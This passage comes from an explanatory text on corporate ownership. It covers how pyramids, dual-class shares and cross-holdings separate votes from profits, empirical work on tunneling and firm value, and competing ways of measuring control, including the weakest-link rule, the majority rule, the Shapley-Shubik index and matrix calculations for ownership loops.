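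ABB's shares together carried about 69.25 million votes, so holding 20 percent of the votes took about 13.85 million. The cheapest way to get them was to buy only the 5-krona shares, at a total par value of about 69 million kronor. ABB's whole capital had a par value of about 1,551 million kronor, so an investor could get 20 percent of the votes with 4.46 percent of the capital.

ABB's controllers had put in much more capital than its share structure required. Incentive, the company through which the Wallenbergs controlled ABB, held 24.3 percent of ABB's capital and 32.8 percent of its votes. The Wallenberg Group, a voting arrangement led by Investor, held 32.8 percent of Incentive's capital, equivalent to about 8 percent of ABB's. The family's own share was smaller because Investor also had outside shareholders. The pyramid therefore did more than the share classes to separate the Wallenbergs'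 votes in ABB from their profits.

### How often controllers use each device

ABB was unusual. Across the large companies in the 27 economies that La Porta and colleagues studied, buying 20 percent of the votes took 18.6 percent of the capital on average, which is close to one share, one vote. Scandinavian companies departed much more from that standard. Companies generally made far less use of high-vote and low-vote shares than their national laws allowed.

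Pyramids were more common, appearing in 26 percent of the companies with an ultimate controller, even though La Porta and colleagues counted a chain as a pyramid only if it ran through a listed company. The figure was 31 percent in countries with weak protection for small shareholders and 18 percent in the others. Cross-holdings within the chain of control were rare outside a few countries such as Sweden and Germany. Only six of the 27 economies restricted them by law, and cross-holdings were, if anything, more common in those six.

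The average for share classes probably understates their importance because La Porta and colleagues looked only at each sampled company's own share classes. Barrick therefore counts as having one vote per share, even though Munk's control depended on Horsham's shares.

### The wedge and a company's market value

If controllers with a small profit share waste or take money, investors should pay less for shares in their companies. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (2002), using 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies at the end of 1996. They calculated the largest shareholder's cash-flow rights by multiplying the stakes along each ownership chain, and measured control rights by the smallest stake in each chain. For example, a family with 11 percent of one company that owned 21 percent of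 another had 11 percent of the control rights in the second company and about 2 percent of the cash-flow rights. They measured value as the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets in the accounts.

With industry, company size, age, sales growth and investment held constant, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the largest shareholder's cash-flow rights went with a ratio about 6.4 percent above the average. A typical increase in the wedge went with a ratio about 5.3 percent below it. Large wedges accounted for most of the discount. Companies with a wedge above about 15 percentage points had clearly lower values than those with a smaller one, but a small wedge made no significant difference compared with none.

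The discount appeared in all eight economies, but it was statistically significant only in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Pyramids, cross-holdings and dual-class shares were each associated with lower company values, but none of these effects was significant on its own. Claessens and colleagues concluded that the separation of votes from profits matters more than the device that produces it. However, their sample included only 43 dual-class companies, so they could hardly have detected a separate effect for dual-class shares.

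These results show that companies with large wedges were worth less in 1996, but not that the wedge lowered their value. Claessens and colleagues considered one form of reverse causation, in which owners who thought their shares overpriced sold some while keeping control, and prices then fell. They thought this unlikely because ownership in the region changes slowly. But families might also have put their less promising businesses into pyramids from the start, and a comparison of companies in a single year cannot rule that out.

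### Following money within a group

A more direct test is to look for *tunneling*, in which a controller moves profits out of companies where she has a small claim on them and into companies where she has a larger one. She might do it through low-interest loans, inflated prices or asset sales between the companies. The Indian company Kalyani Steels, for instance, had invested more than two thirds of its net worth in other companies of its group and earned less than 1 percent a year on those investments.

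Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002), in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, looked for evidence of tunneling in the accounts of Indian companies from 1989 to 1999. When an industry has a good year, each company in it should earn extra profit, which they predicted from the company's assets and the returns of the other companies in the industry. Suppose a company should have earned an extra 100 rupees. If its controller has a small claim on its profits and is tunneling, the company will report less than 100, and some of the rest should appear in other companies of the group. If the controller has a large claim, the extra profit should stay in the company.

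Independent companies reported about 1.05 rupees of extra profit for each rupee predicted, while group companies reported about 0.75. Among group companies, the shortfall was larger where directors owned fewer shares. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that about 61 percent of the missing profit reappeared elsewhere in the group, and it came mainly from companies where directors owned little. These results fit tunneling, but the ownership data were crude. The study used directors' shares as a proxy for the controlling family's and had no data on indirect stakes.

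Ten years later, Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, found serious problems with the result. The database had left out companies that later failed. Restoring these and adding more companies increased the sample for the same years from under 19,000 yearly observations to more than 47,000. When Siegel and Choudhury also accounted for how one company's results are related from year to year, the difference between group and independent companies was no longer statistically significant.

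They also offered an innocent explanation for the original gap. Indian group companies did more manufacturing, while independent ones more often resold finished goods. A manufacturer that gets a rush of orders has to spend more on energy, repairs and marketing, so less of the windfall becomes profit. They compared two West Bengal coal companies of similar size, the independent Gujarat NRE Coke and Himadri Chemicals, which belonged to a group. Between 2002 and 2004, Gujarat NRE made profits of 17 to 47 percent of sales, while Himadri made 4 to 5 percent. Himadri's business can explain its lower margins without tunneling. It turned coal into a range of other products and spent 5 to 7 percent of its sales on energy, compared with 1 percent or less at Gujarat NRE.

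This reexamination makes the Indian accounts poor evidence that groups typically tunnel, though Siegel and Choudhury still think that a sizeable minority do. The evidence from China is more direct, because researchers could see the loans and didn't have to infer them from missing profits. Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010), in *Tunneling through intercorporate loans*, found that controlling shareholders had used loans to take billions of yuan from hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006.

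Loans within Chilean groups seem to have been much less harmful. *The internal capital markets of business groups* (2014) covers these loans from 1990 to 2009. Controllers tended to have larger cash-flow rights in the companies that borrowed than in those that lent, as one would expect with tunneling. But there was no robust evidence that minority shareholders lost out, and the borrowers invested more and earned higher returns on equity than other companies. Chile regulates such loans strictly and requires companies to disclose them, which may explain the difference from China.

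### Pyramids as a source of finance

Separating votes from profits does not fully explain why pyramids are so common. A family could get the same separation in a single company by using dual-class shares, and some pyramids create hardly any gap between votes and profits. Almeida and Wolfenzon (2006) argue in *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups* that families build pyramids to pay for new companies.

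Suppose a family owns half of company A, which has $20 million in cash, and wants to start company B. B will cost $100 million and bring in $120 million, but the law is weak and everyone expects the family to divert $36 million of that. This leaves $84 million for B's shareholders, so outside investors will put in at most that much. If the family starts B on its own, it can add only its half of A's cash, $10 million, and falls $6 million short. If A starts B, the family can use all $20 million, and the project goes ahead.

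The pyramid also shifts part of the cost of the diversion to A's other shareholders. Say A puts in its $20 million and outside investors put in $80 million in exchange for $80 million of B's payout. A gets the remaining $4 million and so loses $16 million, half of which falls on A's other shareholders. The family ends up with the $36 million it diverted plus half of A's $4 million, for a total of $38 million, compared with the $10 million it would have had without B.

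In the Almeida and Wolfenzon model, a family chooses a pyramid when B's shareholders will get back less than B costs, and sets up B directly when they will get back more. Investors in A may expect this and pay less for their shares at the start, which makes up for the later loss. But the family may not want to rule out pyramids in advance, because without one it might be unable to pay for B.

Under this theory, families use pyramids for the companies from which they expect to divert a lot of money, so the pyramid need not cause the diversion. A low market value at the bottom of a pyramid could therefore reflect which companies families put there. The theory is hardly a defence of pyramids, however, because a family's preference for one depends on being able to divert money.

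*How Do Internal Capital Markets Work?* (Buchuk, Larrain and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence that groups move money to where it is needed. In an emerging market during the 2008–09 recession, loans between companies in the same group rose quickly. The companies at the centre of the ownership network borrowed more and lent more at the same time, which suggests that they were passing money on to other members.

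Masulis, Pham and Zein (2008), in *Pyramids*, looked for benefits to member companies on a larger scale, across 845 family groups with 2,526 listed companies in 45 countries. In a simple comparison, group companies had lower market values relative to their assets than independent ones. But companies that cannot easily raise money from outsiders may be more likely to join groups. After correcting for this, they found that membership raised a company's value. Within groups, value also increased toward the bottom of the pyramid, where the family's cash-flow rights are smallest.

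That is nearly the opposite of what Claessens and colleagues found in East Asia. One possible reason is that investors were paying for the growth prospects of companies at the bottom, which tended to be risky and to invest heavily. The correction for joining a group also depends on a statistical model of which companies join, and nobody can observe what the same company would have been worth on its own. Groups probably help some members raise money, and a large wedge probably makes abuse more tempting. The net effect seems to depend heavily on the country's law and on the family.

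### Whose votes and whose profits?

The size of a wedge depends on who the controller is. This is easy to decide for Munk but harder for Daimler-Benz, where Deutsche Bank had 24.4 percent of the votes. If each share carried one vote, the bank was also entitled to 24.4 percent of the profits, and there was no wedge. But the managers who voted the bank's shares presumably owned very little of the bank. If they were the controllers, the wedge was almost 24.4 percentage points.

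Claessens and colleagues treated widely held parent companies and banks as the owners of the firms they controlled. They found that firms with a large gap between the controller's votes and its share of profits traded at a discount when a family was in control. They found weaker signs of a discount under state control and no significant discount when the controller was a widely held company or bank. They suggest that managers of widely held parents have fewer ways to divert money to themselves. The result may also reflect how they measured the gap, because they compared the parent's votes with the parent's share of profits, while the people making the decisions had a much smaller claim on those profits.

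The same problem can arise with a human owner at the top. If the founder of A never uses her votes and lets B's managers choose C's directors, the ownership data will still show her with a 38-point wedge. Her 13.3 percent of the profits would then be a poor guide to how C is run, because the people running it have their own incentives.

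## The weakest-link rule and its rivals

The founder's 38-point wedge in C depends on scoring her control at 51 percent, the size of each stake in her chain. But the other shareholders can never outvote her, so one could equally score her control at 100 percent, which gives a wedge of about 87 points. Comparing wedges across thousands of companies requires a fixed rule for turning a chain of stakes into one number, and the most common is the *weakest-link rule*.

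### How the rule works

Under the weakest-link rule, a holder's control of the company at the end of a chain equals the smallest voting stake in that chain. In the earlier example, a family holds 11 percent of A, which holds 21 percent of B. The family therefore has 11 percent control of B and about 2.3 percent of its profits. When several chains lead to B, the researcher takes the smallest stake in each and adds them. If the family also held 5 percent of B directly, its control would be 16 percent and its share of the profits 7.3 percent.

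*Beyond cash flow and voting rights* (Almeida, Park and colleagues, 2008) explains the rule by asking what an outsider would need in order to challenge the family. Someone who bought 11 percent of A would have as much say over B as the family does, without buying any shares in B.

The rule's origin is disputed. Edwards and Weichenrieder (2009), in *Control rights, pyramids, and the measurement of ownership concentration*, trace it to La Porta and colleagues. Almeida, Park and colleagues (2010), in *The structure and formation of business groups*, disagree. La Porta and colleagues' 1999 procedure supports the second view, because it credited a holder with all the votes held by any company the holder controlled. If a family controls A with a 30 percent stake and A holds 40 percent of B, that procedure gives the family 40 percent of B's votes, while the weakest-link rule gives it only 30 percent.

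The two large regional studies mentioned earlier made the rule standard. Claessens, Djankov and Lang (2000), in *The separation of ownership and control in East Asian Corporations*, found that more than two thirds of the companies they studied in nine countries had a single controlling shareholder. In every country, pyramids and cross-holdings often gave shareholders a larger share of the votes than of the profits, and the gap was largest in family-controlled companies and small companies.

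*Who Controls East Asian Corporations*, a World Bank note on the same nine economies, added up the companies each family controlled in December 1996. The ten largest families controlled half of the listed corporate sector, by market value, in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, and about a third in Hong Kong and Korea. In Indonesia and the Philippines, one family in each country controlled about 17 percent.

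Faccio and Lang (2002), in *The ultimate ownership of Western European corporations*, found that 44 percent of the companies they studied were controlled by families and 37 percent were widely held. Widely held companies were more important in Britain and Ireland, and family companies on the continent. Pyramids and dual-class shares gave the largest shareholders extra control, but their share of the votes differed significantly from their share of the profits in only a few countries.

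The threshold largely determines who counts as a controller in these studies, as in the 1999 procedure. The weakest-link rule matters more for the size of the wedge between control rights and cash-flow rights.

### Different positions with the same score

Edwards and Weichenrieder's main complaint is that nobody derived the rule from a theory of how votes produce control. As a result, very different positions can get the same score. Suppose one person owns 26 percent of a company and another owns 90 percent of a different company, and each of these companies holds 25 percent of a third. Both people score 25 percent in the third company, although only the 90 percent owner is sure to win every vote at the company in between. The length of the chain doesn't affect the score either. A direct stake of 25 percent scores the same as a chain of four 25 percent stakes, even though a rival might outvote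 the owner at any link in the chain.

The weakest-link rule also gives the same score wherever the small stake is in the chain. Suppose Ann holds 20 percent of A, which holds 51 percent of B, while Bob holds 51 percent of C, which holds 20 percent of D. Ann's control of B and Bob's control of D both score 20 percent, and each has a claim to 10.2 percent of the profits of the company at the bottom. A rival could outvote Ann in A, but could not take B from her by buying B's other shares, because A has the majority. Bob's majority in C is safe, but a rival could outvote C by buying 21 percent of D.

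Now suppose a single investor owns all the other shares in B and D. Ann's position hardly changes, because A still has 51 percent of B. Bob has no power over D, because the investor has 80 percent of it. Ann and Bob both still score 20 percent.

### Several owners and several chains

When a company has several ultimate owners, their scores can add up to more than 100 percent. In an example from Edwards and Weichenrieder, two companies each hold 50 percent of a third company. One has owners with 25 and 75 percent, and the other has owners with 60 and 40 percent. The four owners' scores in the third company are 25, 50, 50 and 40 percent, for a total of 165 percent.

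Some researchers record only the largest owner, while others divide control equally among all the owners above the threshold. Claessens and colleagues consider a company in which a family has 30 percent of the votes and a widely held corporation has 10 percent. If control is divided equally, each gets half with a 10 percent threshold, and the family gets all of it with a 20 percent threshold. Neither result fits the corporation's position, because it has some control but less than the family.

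Companies with a second large owner are fairly common. Edwards and Weichenrieder cite a study that identified controllers using a 20 percent threshold. It found that another ultimate owner had at least 10 percent of the votes in 45 percent of the European companies with a controller and 32 percent of the Asian ones.

Even one owner can score more than 100 percent, because the rule may count the same votes several times. Almeida and colleagues construct a small group in which a family scores 105 percent. Lee Kun-Hee's stakes in the Samsung companies show how votes are counted twice. Samsung Life held 8.7 percent of Samsung Electronics, and Lee was linked to that stake by two chains. One began with his own shares in Samsung Life, and the other went through Cheil Jedang, which held shares in Samsung Life. The 8.7 percent is the smallest stake in both chains, so the rule counts it twice. Lee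 scores 28.9 percent, although he and the two companies together had only 20.2 percent of the votes.

Cross-holdings cause a further problem. Suppose a shareholder has 25 percent of A, A owns all of B, and B owns 50 percent of A. Claessens and colleagues would score the shareholder's control of A at 50 percent, counting 25 percent directly and another 25 percent through B. Edwards and Weichenrieder object that whoever manages B has half the votes in A and so can never be outvoted there. Since A owns B, A's board chooses B's directors. The people running A could therefore ignore the shareholder and block their own removal, even though the rule would assign that shareholder 50 percent control.

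### Counting only majorities

Chapelle and Szafarz (2005), in *Controlling firms through the Majority Voting Rule*, build their method on the fact that a holder with more than half the votes wins. It has two steps:

1. If someone has more than half the votes in a company, raise that holder's control to 100 percent and reduce everyone else's to zero. If nobody does, leave the stakes as they are.
2. Multiply the adjusted stakes along each chain and add the chains together.

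Under this *majority rule*, the founder's control of C is 100 percent. Chapelle and Szafarz then divide a holder's control by its share of the profits to get a *control ratio*, which is about 7.5 for the founder.

Adding up the chains before working out who controls each company can give the wrong answer. Suppose a fund holds 40 percent of A and 40 percent of B, and a family holds 60 percent of A and 9 percent of B. A holds the remaining 51 percent of B. The fund is entitled to 60.4 percent of B's profits (40 percent plus 40 percent of 51 percent), so it would appear to control B. But the family chooses A's directors, and A can decide every majority vote in B. The family therefore controls B with less than 40 percent of its profits.

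The 2005 method can still miss a majority that a holder assembles from several sources. A family that holds 40 percent of B and 60 percent of A, which holds another 20 percent of B, can cast 60 percent of B's votes. Chapelle and Szafarz dealt with this in *Control consolidation with a threshold* (2006). They add the votes a company holds to those of its controller, check whether this creates any new majorities, and repeat until nothing changes. They don't credit a holder with the votes of a company that it partly owns but someone else controls.

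Chapelle and Szafarz argue for a 50 percent threshold mainly because any lower one could give one company two separate controllers. They also ask why anyone would tie up money in more than half of a company if a smaller stake were enough to control it. In Austria, Belgium, Germany and Italy, the largest block in the median listed company is above 50 percent, but in the United States and Britain it is below 10 percent. Even where majorities are common, owners may just be paying for more secure control than a smaller stake would give them. Chapelle and Szafarz accept that holders with less than half can have some control, though a takeover could end it.

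The Belgian Frère family, one of the two possible controllers of Electrabel, provides an example of a stake of exactly 50 percent. In December 2003 its group had 22 shareholdings on up to seven levels. The family had majority control of the holding company CNP with only 40 percent of the profits, which gives a control ratio of 2.5. Further down, the group owned half of Parjointco. Power Corporation, the holding company of the Canadian Desmarais family, owned the other half. The Frères therefore scored 50 percent in Parjointco and in the two holding companies below it, Pargesa and GBL.

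Chapelle and Szafarz point out that a threshold of 49.9 percent would at least double the Frères' control ratios from Parjointco down. Both families would then have full control of the same company, the contradiction the majority rule is meant to prevent. But the calculation left out an agreement between the families, lasting until 2014, about Pargesa and its investments. While they cooperated, neither "50 percent control each" nor "no controller" described the situation very well.

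### The highest threshold that still gives control

The *critical control threshold* does not require choosing a single threshold in advance. Almeida and colleagues developed it for Korean business groups (chaebols), whose many overlapping chains make the weakest-link rule hard to apply.

For any threshold, a family controls a company if its own votes, plus those of the other companies it controls, reach that threshold. As the threshold rises, the family loses control of companies, and losing one may also mean losing the votes it needs to control another. A company's critical control threshold is the highest threshold at which the family still controls it.

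Based on the stakes given earlier, Lee's critical control threshold in Samsung Electronics is 15 percent. At any higher threshold, he does not control Samsung Life, and without its votes he falls well short of the threshold in Samsung Electronics. This measure avoids the double counting that gave him 28.9 percent under the weakest-link rule.

In a single chain, the two methods give the same answer. The critical control threshold also works when chains overlap or form loops. About a quarter of the yearly observations in the Korean data involved companies in such loops.

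The data covered 1,085 companies in 47 family groups between 1998 and 2004. In the median company, the family was entitled to 13 percent of the profits. The family and its companies together had 68 percent of the votes, but the critical control threshold was 30 percent. Going by these medians, the gap between control and profits was about 55 points when measured by votes and 17 when measured by the threshold. The family could cast most of the votes in companies at the bottom of the group, but its power to do so depended on much smaller stakes higher up.

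### How often a shareholder's votes decide the outcome

How much control a stake gives also depends on who holds the other shares. The *Shapley-Shubik index* measures this using every possible order in which shareholders could join a coalition one at a time. A shareholder's score is the fraction of those orders in which its votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

If decisions take a simple majority, a shareholder with 40 percent of the votes scores 0.67 on the index when a very large number of small shareholders hold the rest. Against two shareholders with 30 percent each, the same stake scores only 0.33, because any two of the three can form a majority, so each is equally likely to cast the deciding votes. A majority holder always scores 1. The index can therefore show a gap between a shareholder's control and share of profits even in a single company with one vote per share.

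Edwards and Weichenrieder extend the index to chains by calculating it at each company and multiplying the results. They concede that the product isn't the true index for a pyramid, which is harder to compute, but consider it a plausible substitute. They decided against the other well-known measure, the Banzhaf index, because it gives a shareholder with 5 percent complete control if all the other shareholders are tiny.

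One example is the German company Linotype-Hell. Siemens held a third of its votes, a company called Frega held a sixth, and small shareholders held the rest. The Siemens family had 10 percent of the votes in Siemens, whose other shares were widely scattered. Commerzbank, a German bank, had 40 percent of Frega, and three others had 20 percent each.

Applied to each chain, the weakest-link rule gives each of Frega's four owners 16.7 percent and the Siemens family 10 percent. So Commerzbank scores the same as owners with half its stake, and all four rank above the family. On the Shapley-Shubik index, Commerzbank scores 5.6 percent, the Siemens family 4.9 percent, and the other three owners 1.9 percent each. This ranking is more plausible, though the small gap between Commerzbank and the Siemens family probably means little.

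### One family, four scores

Suppose a family holds 30 percent of A and 10 percent of B, and A holds 25 percent of B. Countless small investors own the other shares in both companies. The family is entitled to 17.5 percent of B's profits, and its control of B depends on the method:

| Method | Control of B | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link rule | 35% | 10%, plus the smaller of 30% and 25% |
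| Critical control threshold | 30% | The highest threshold at which the family keeps A and its votes in B |
| Shapley-Shubik index | about 23% | 0.09 directly, plus 0.43 × 0.33 through A |
| Majority rule | 17.5% | 10%, plus 30% of 25%, as nobody has a majority |

The weakest-link rule and the critical control threshold differ because they measure different things. If the family controls A, it can cast 35 percent of B's votes, which here is also the weakest-link score. But the family has only 30 percent of A. If the threshold for control were 31 percent, it would lose A and be left with its own 10 percent of B. An outsider might therefore find it easier to challenge the family in A than to collect more than 35 percent of B.

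The Shapley-Shubik score depends on treating the family and A as separate voters in B. If A always votes with the family, they form a single block of 35 percent, which would score about 0.54. The family's 30 percent may well be enough to dominate A when the other shareholders are small, so 23 percent is probably too low. The majority rule gives the family no more control than its share of the profits, which also seems too low, because it gives a minority holder facing thousands of small shareholders no advantage over them beyond the size of its stake.

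The majority rule does better with Ann and Bob. If a single investor owns the rest of B and D, Bob's control of D falls to zero under both the majority rule and the Shapley-Shubik index, while Ann keeps hers. The weakest-link rule and the critical control threshold still give them 20 percent each because neither depends on how the other shareholders' votes are distributed.

### Testing the measures against share values

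Edwards and Weichenrieder tested several measures on 207 listed non-financial German companies from 1991 to 1993. They expected a company to be worth more when its largest owner had a bigger share of the profits. More control could raise the company's value by letting the owner supervise the managers, or lower it by letting the owner take private benefits. They measured value as the ratio of the market value of a company's equity to its book value.

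They tried three measures of control, applying each first to direct shareholders only and then to the ultimate owners at the top of the chains. One measure used plain votes, with the weakest-link rule for the chains. The other two were Shapley-Shubik indices, one requiring a simple majority and the other 75 percent of the votes, because some major decisions in Germany need that much. The regressions compared each company with itself over the three years, holding constant its size, growth, debt and some other factors.

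| Measure | Average control of the largest owner | Average wedge, in points | More control linked to lower value, more profit rights to higher value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct votes | 58% | 2 | Yes |
| Direct, index with simple majority | 78% | 23 | Weakly |
| Direct, index with 75% majority | 62% | 7 | Yes |
| Chains, weakest-link rule | 51% | 8 | No |
| Chains, index with simple majority | 69% | 26 | Yes |
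| Chains, index with 75% majority | 52% | 9 | Mixed |

With the weakest-link rule, neither control nor profit rights had any visible effect on value. The problem seemed to come from companies in pyramids, where the rule has to combine several stakes and the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For companies outside pyramids, the rule uses direct votes, and the results had the expected signs.

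Measures based on ultimate owners, found by tracing the chains, didn't explain share values better than those based on direct shareholders. Edwards and Weichenrieder suggest that pyramids may often exist for reasons other than separating votes from profits, such as raising money within a group. But they acknowledge that all of their ways of combining stakes may be wrong.

The sample probably made it harder to find an effect of pyramids. It left out companies whose chains ended at an unlisted firm with unknown owners, so it had disproportionately few pyramids. Ownership also varied much less over time than between companies, so comparing each company with itself over three years reveals little. Even if tracing didn't help explain share values, it could still correctly identify who chooses a company's directors.

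Other studies have produced results more favorable to the weakest-link rule. Claessens and colleagues used it in 2002 and found lower values in East Asian companies with large wedges. Edwards and Weichenrieder cite a similar result for continental Europe, but they object that these studies assumed the rule was right and never compared it with an alternative.

### Two hypotheses in one test

Prigge (2007), in *The Performance of Measures of Shareholder Influence*, objects to any use of share values to judge measures of control. Such a test assumes that control affects a company's success in a known way. If a measure fails to explain share values, we cannot tell from the test whether it is a bad measure of control or whether control does not affect values as expected.

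Prigge was criticising an earlier paper, Edwards and Weichenrieder (2004), *How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?*, which used the same kind of test on 97 large German companies. The objection also applies to the 2009 version. In 2004, Edwards and Weichenrieder found that votes combined with the weakest-link rule explained values better than the Banzhaf index did, and they rejected the index. In 2009, they rejected the weakest-link rule. Prigge adds that other researchers using this approach obtained different results again.

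Comparing the measures with something closer to control itself would be better. Prigge did this for German listed companies between 1997 and 2000, using the share of board members with ties to a shareholder. For the largest shareholder, the plain percentage of votes did at least as well as any version of the Shapley-Shubik or Banzhaf index. For the second largest, taking account of the largest shareholder's strength helped, but a simple adjustment to the vote percentage worked about as well as an index.

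When Prigge then excluded the companies with a majority shareholder, none of the measures explained who had people on the board. This is a more serious problem than the choice between formulas, because the measures worked only where a majority shareholder made control fairly obvious, and researchers most need them for the other companies.

Board ties are also an imperfect measure of control, since a shareholder may influence managers without having anyone on the board. But some minority shareholders do get seats. Albert Frère controlled only 12.3 percent of the votes in the French utility Suez, according to Chapelle and Szafarz, but he and his partner Paul Desmarais Jr. both sat on its board.

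### When to use the weakest-link rule

The weakest-link rule is useful for comparing many companies across countries because it requires data only on large stakes. Researchers can ignore small shareholders, and differences in national disclosure rules matter less. The critical control threshold also requires little information about small shareholders, but researchers have to map the whole group. To use a voting-power index, they have to know or assume how everyone else's votes are distributed.

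The rule also has a clear meaning in a single chain. A score of 11 percent means that an outsider could match the holder's stake at some point in the chain by buying 11 percent of one company. The score does not measure the holder's share of power or how often the holder will win votes, since someone with 51 percent at every level scores 51 percent and wins every majority vote.

The rule's flaws matter more for some companies than for others. Faccio and Lang found that multiple chains and cross-holdings were uncommon in Europe, so double counting can't have distorted their results much. In the Korean groups, where both were common, the critical control threshold is a better choice. For a single company with several large shareholders, one should look at all their stakes and any agreements between them before relying on a score.

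## Loops, cross-holdings and very large networks

Looking up shareholders level by level works only if the search eventually runs out of companies to look up. When companies own each other, the search can repeat forever. Suppose Carol holds 50 percent of company A, and company B holds the other 50 percent. A holds 60 percent of B, and outside investors hold the remaining 40 percent. Looking up A's shareholders leads to B, and looking up B's leads back to A.

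### Adding up endless paths

The loop gives Carol infinitely many paths to A's profits. She has 50 percent directly. A second path runs from Carol to A, from A to B and from B back to A, and multiplying the stakes along it gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 percent. Another trip round the loop adds 4.5 percent, the next adds 1.35 percent, and so on. Each trip adds 30 percent as much as the one before, so the total approaches 0.5 / (1 − 0.3), or about 71 percent. Her share of B's profits is 60 percent of that, or about 43 percent. The outside investors get the rest, which is about 29 percent of A's profits and 57 percent of B's.

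This total over all direct and indirect paths is a holder's *integrated ownership* of a company. For larger groups, researchers calculate it from an *ownership matrix*, a table of who directly holds how much of what. For the two companies it looks like this:

| | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Held by A | 0 | 0.6 |
| Held by B | 0.5 | 0 |

Call this matrix M, and write Carol's direct stakes in A and B as d = (0.5, 0). Multiplying d by M gives what she holds through one company, which is 30 percent of B. Multiplying by M again gives what she holds through two, which is the 15 percent of A from the first trip round the loop. Her integrated ownership x is the sum of all these terms:

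x = d + dM + dM² + … = d(I − M)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Inverting I − M corresponds to dividing by 1 − 0.3 above, and it works for any number of companies at once.

Chapelle and Szafarz point out that this calculation can count the same profits more than once. A and B are shareholders too, and adding their integrated shares of A to those of Carol and the outside investors gives 214 percent, because the same profits count when they reach B and again when they reach B's owners. The remedy is to multiply each holder's figure by the fraction of that holder that nobody in the matrix owns. This fraction is one for Carol and the outside investors and zero for A and B, so only the 71 and 29 percent remain.

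### When there is no outside owner

Now suppose A and B each hold 99 percent of the other, and Carol holds the last 1 percent of each. She is still entitled to all the profits of both companies, because she is the only shareholder outside the pair. But at each company's shareholders' meeting, the other company has 99 votes to her one.

If A and B buy her out, each holds 100 percent of the other. Each trip round the loop then adds as much as the one before, so the sum does not converge, and I − M has no inverse. The equations that gave Carol 71 percent now require only that an owner's share of A equal that owner's share of B, so 0, 40 and 100 percent would all satisfy them.

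A and B now form a *closed loop*, a set of companies that wholly own one another and have no outside owner. In a network of any size, the matrix has no inverse if and only if some group of companies holds all of its members' shares. An inversion error from the software therefore indicates a closed loop, which matters to anyone interested in legal schemes that use such loops to remove a company's human owners.

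But the error may also come from bad data. Ownership databases often leave out small shareholders, and researchers sometimes scale up the known stakes to total 100 percent. Two companies that hold 30 percent of each other would then look like a closed loop if the database omitted their other shareholders.

### Managers who vote their own company's shares

Carol is entitled to 71 percent of A's profits, but she can't replace A's directors against their will. They use A's 60 percent stake in B to choose B's directors, who vote B's half of A's shares, so Carol can at most tie the vote.

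Economists disagree about who gains from cross-holdings. Bebchuk and colleagues treated them as a way for a shareholder with a small stake to keep control. Levy and Szafarz (2011), in *Corporate Control with Cross-Ownership*, object that a rival could buy a slightly larger stake, and that the real beneficiaries are the managers inside the loop. Who gains probably depends on whether the managers stay loyal to the shareholder. In the earlier example, the controller owned 5.6 percent of each of two companies that held 44.4 percent of each other. She kept control as long as the boards voted with her, but if both boards turned against her, they would outvote her by almost eight to one.

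Loops also make it hard to say how a vote will turn out. Suppose two investors each hold 30 percent of both C and D, and C and D hold 40 percent of each other. If the investors agree, their combined 60 percent decides the vote in both companies. If they disagree, C's vote decides the outcome in D, and D's vote decides the outcome in C. The two companies could then both vote yes or both vote no, and the result can depend on which company meets first.

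Levy and Szafarz deal with this by simulation. They start every investor and company with a yes or a no, then have one company at a time vote, in random order, until no further vote would change anything. A holder's control of a company is how often the company ends at yes when the holder starts at yes, minus how often it ends at yes when the holder starts at no. In the example, each investor has 50 percent control of C, and C and D have 25 percent each. These scores needn't add up to 100. In a closed loop of two companies, each has 50 percent control of itself and 50 percent control of the other. The voting method therefore gives an answer where the ownership matrix has none, which is that the companies control themselves, and in practice this means control lies with whoever votes their shares.

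They then applied the method to Allianz, the German insurer whose largest shareholder was Munich Re. They calculated each holder's control of Allianz first as if Allianz and its shareholders had no stakes in each other apart from those in Allianz, and then with the actual cross-holdings:

| Holder | Direct stake in Allianz | Control without cross-holdings | Control with cross-holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
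| Munich Re | 25% | 81.3% | 35.9% |
| Each of three banks | 10% | 18.8% | about 7.7% |
| Bayerische Vereinsbank and the Finck family, each | 5% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| Allianz itself | none | 0% | 59.4% |

The 59.4 percent is too high, as Levy and Szafarz acknowledge. They had no data on the other owners of Allianz's shareholders, so they assumed those owners' votes always split evenly. Under that assumption, Allianz's 5 percent stake in Deutsche Bank was enough to decide how the bank voted, which is hard to believe. But the direction of the result fits the influence Allianz's managers had through these holdings, which an analysis of ultimate owners alone would have missed.

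Allianz is now a historical example. *Germany's Reluctance to Regulate* describes the dismantling of "Germany Inc.", the network of firms centred on banks and insurers. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2023), the average stake of institutional investors in German listed companies grew by 58 percent between 2006 and 2021. Cross-holdings still exist, however. In the published version of their paper, *Cross-Ownership* (2017), Levy and Szafarz also find significant examples in the American mutual fund industry.

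### How the law limits circular voting

American courts have worried about directors voting their own company's shares since at least 1826. The usual objection is that directors can keep themselves in office with votes that belong to the shareholders as a whole. Delaware's corporation law now bars a company's shares from voting if they belong to the company itself or to another company in which it holds, directly or indirectly, a majority of the votes for directors. If Carol's A were a Delaware company, B could not vote its half of A, and Carol's half would decide every election.

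British law goes further and bars a subsidiary from being a shareholder in its parent at all. Under *Prohibition on subsidiary being a member of its holding company*, a chapter of the Companies Act 2006, any transfer of the parent's shares to the subsidiary is void. The chapter makes exceptions for subsidiaries that hold the shares as trustees, personal representatives or authorised securities dealers. Ireland's *Companies Act 2014* has much the same ban.

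These rules depend on a majority, and people have designed loops to stay just short of one. In *Speiser v. Baker* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1987), two men, Marvin Speiser and Leon Baker, used a loop to control a listed company, Health-Chem. Together they held 18 percent of its shares, and another company, Health Med, held 42 percent. Health-Chem owned 95 percent of Health Med's equity, but as preferred shares that carried only about 9 percent of the votes. Speiser and Baker held the rest of Health Med's equity and votes. They could therefore cast 60 percent of Health-Chem's votes, although by the loop formula their share of its profits was only about a third.

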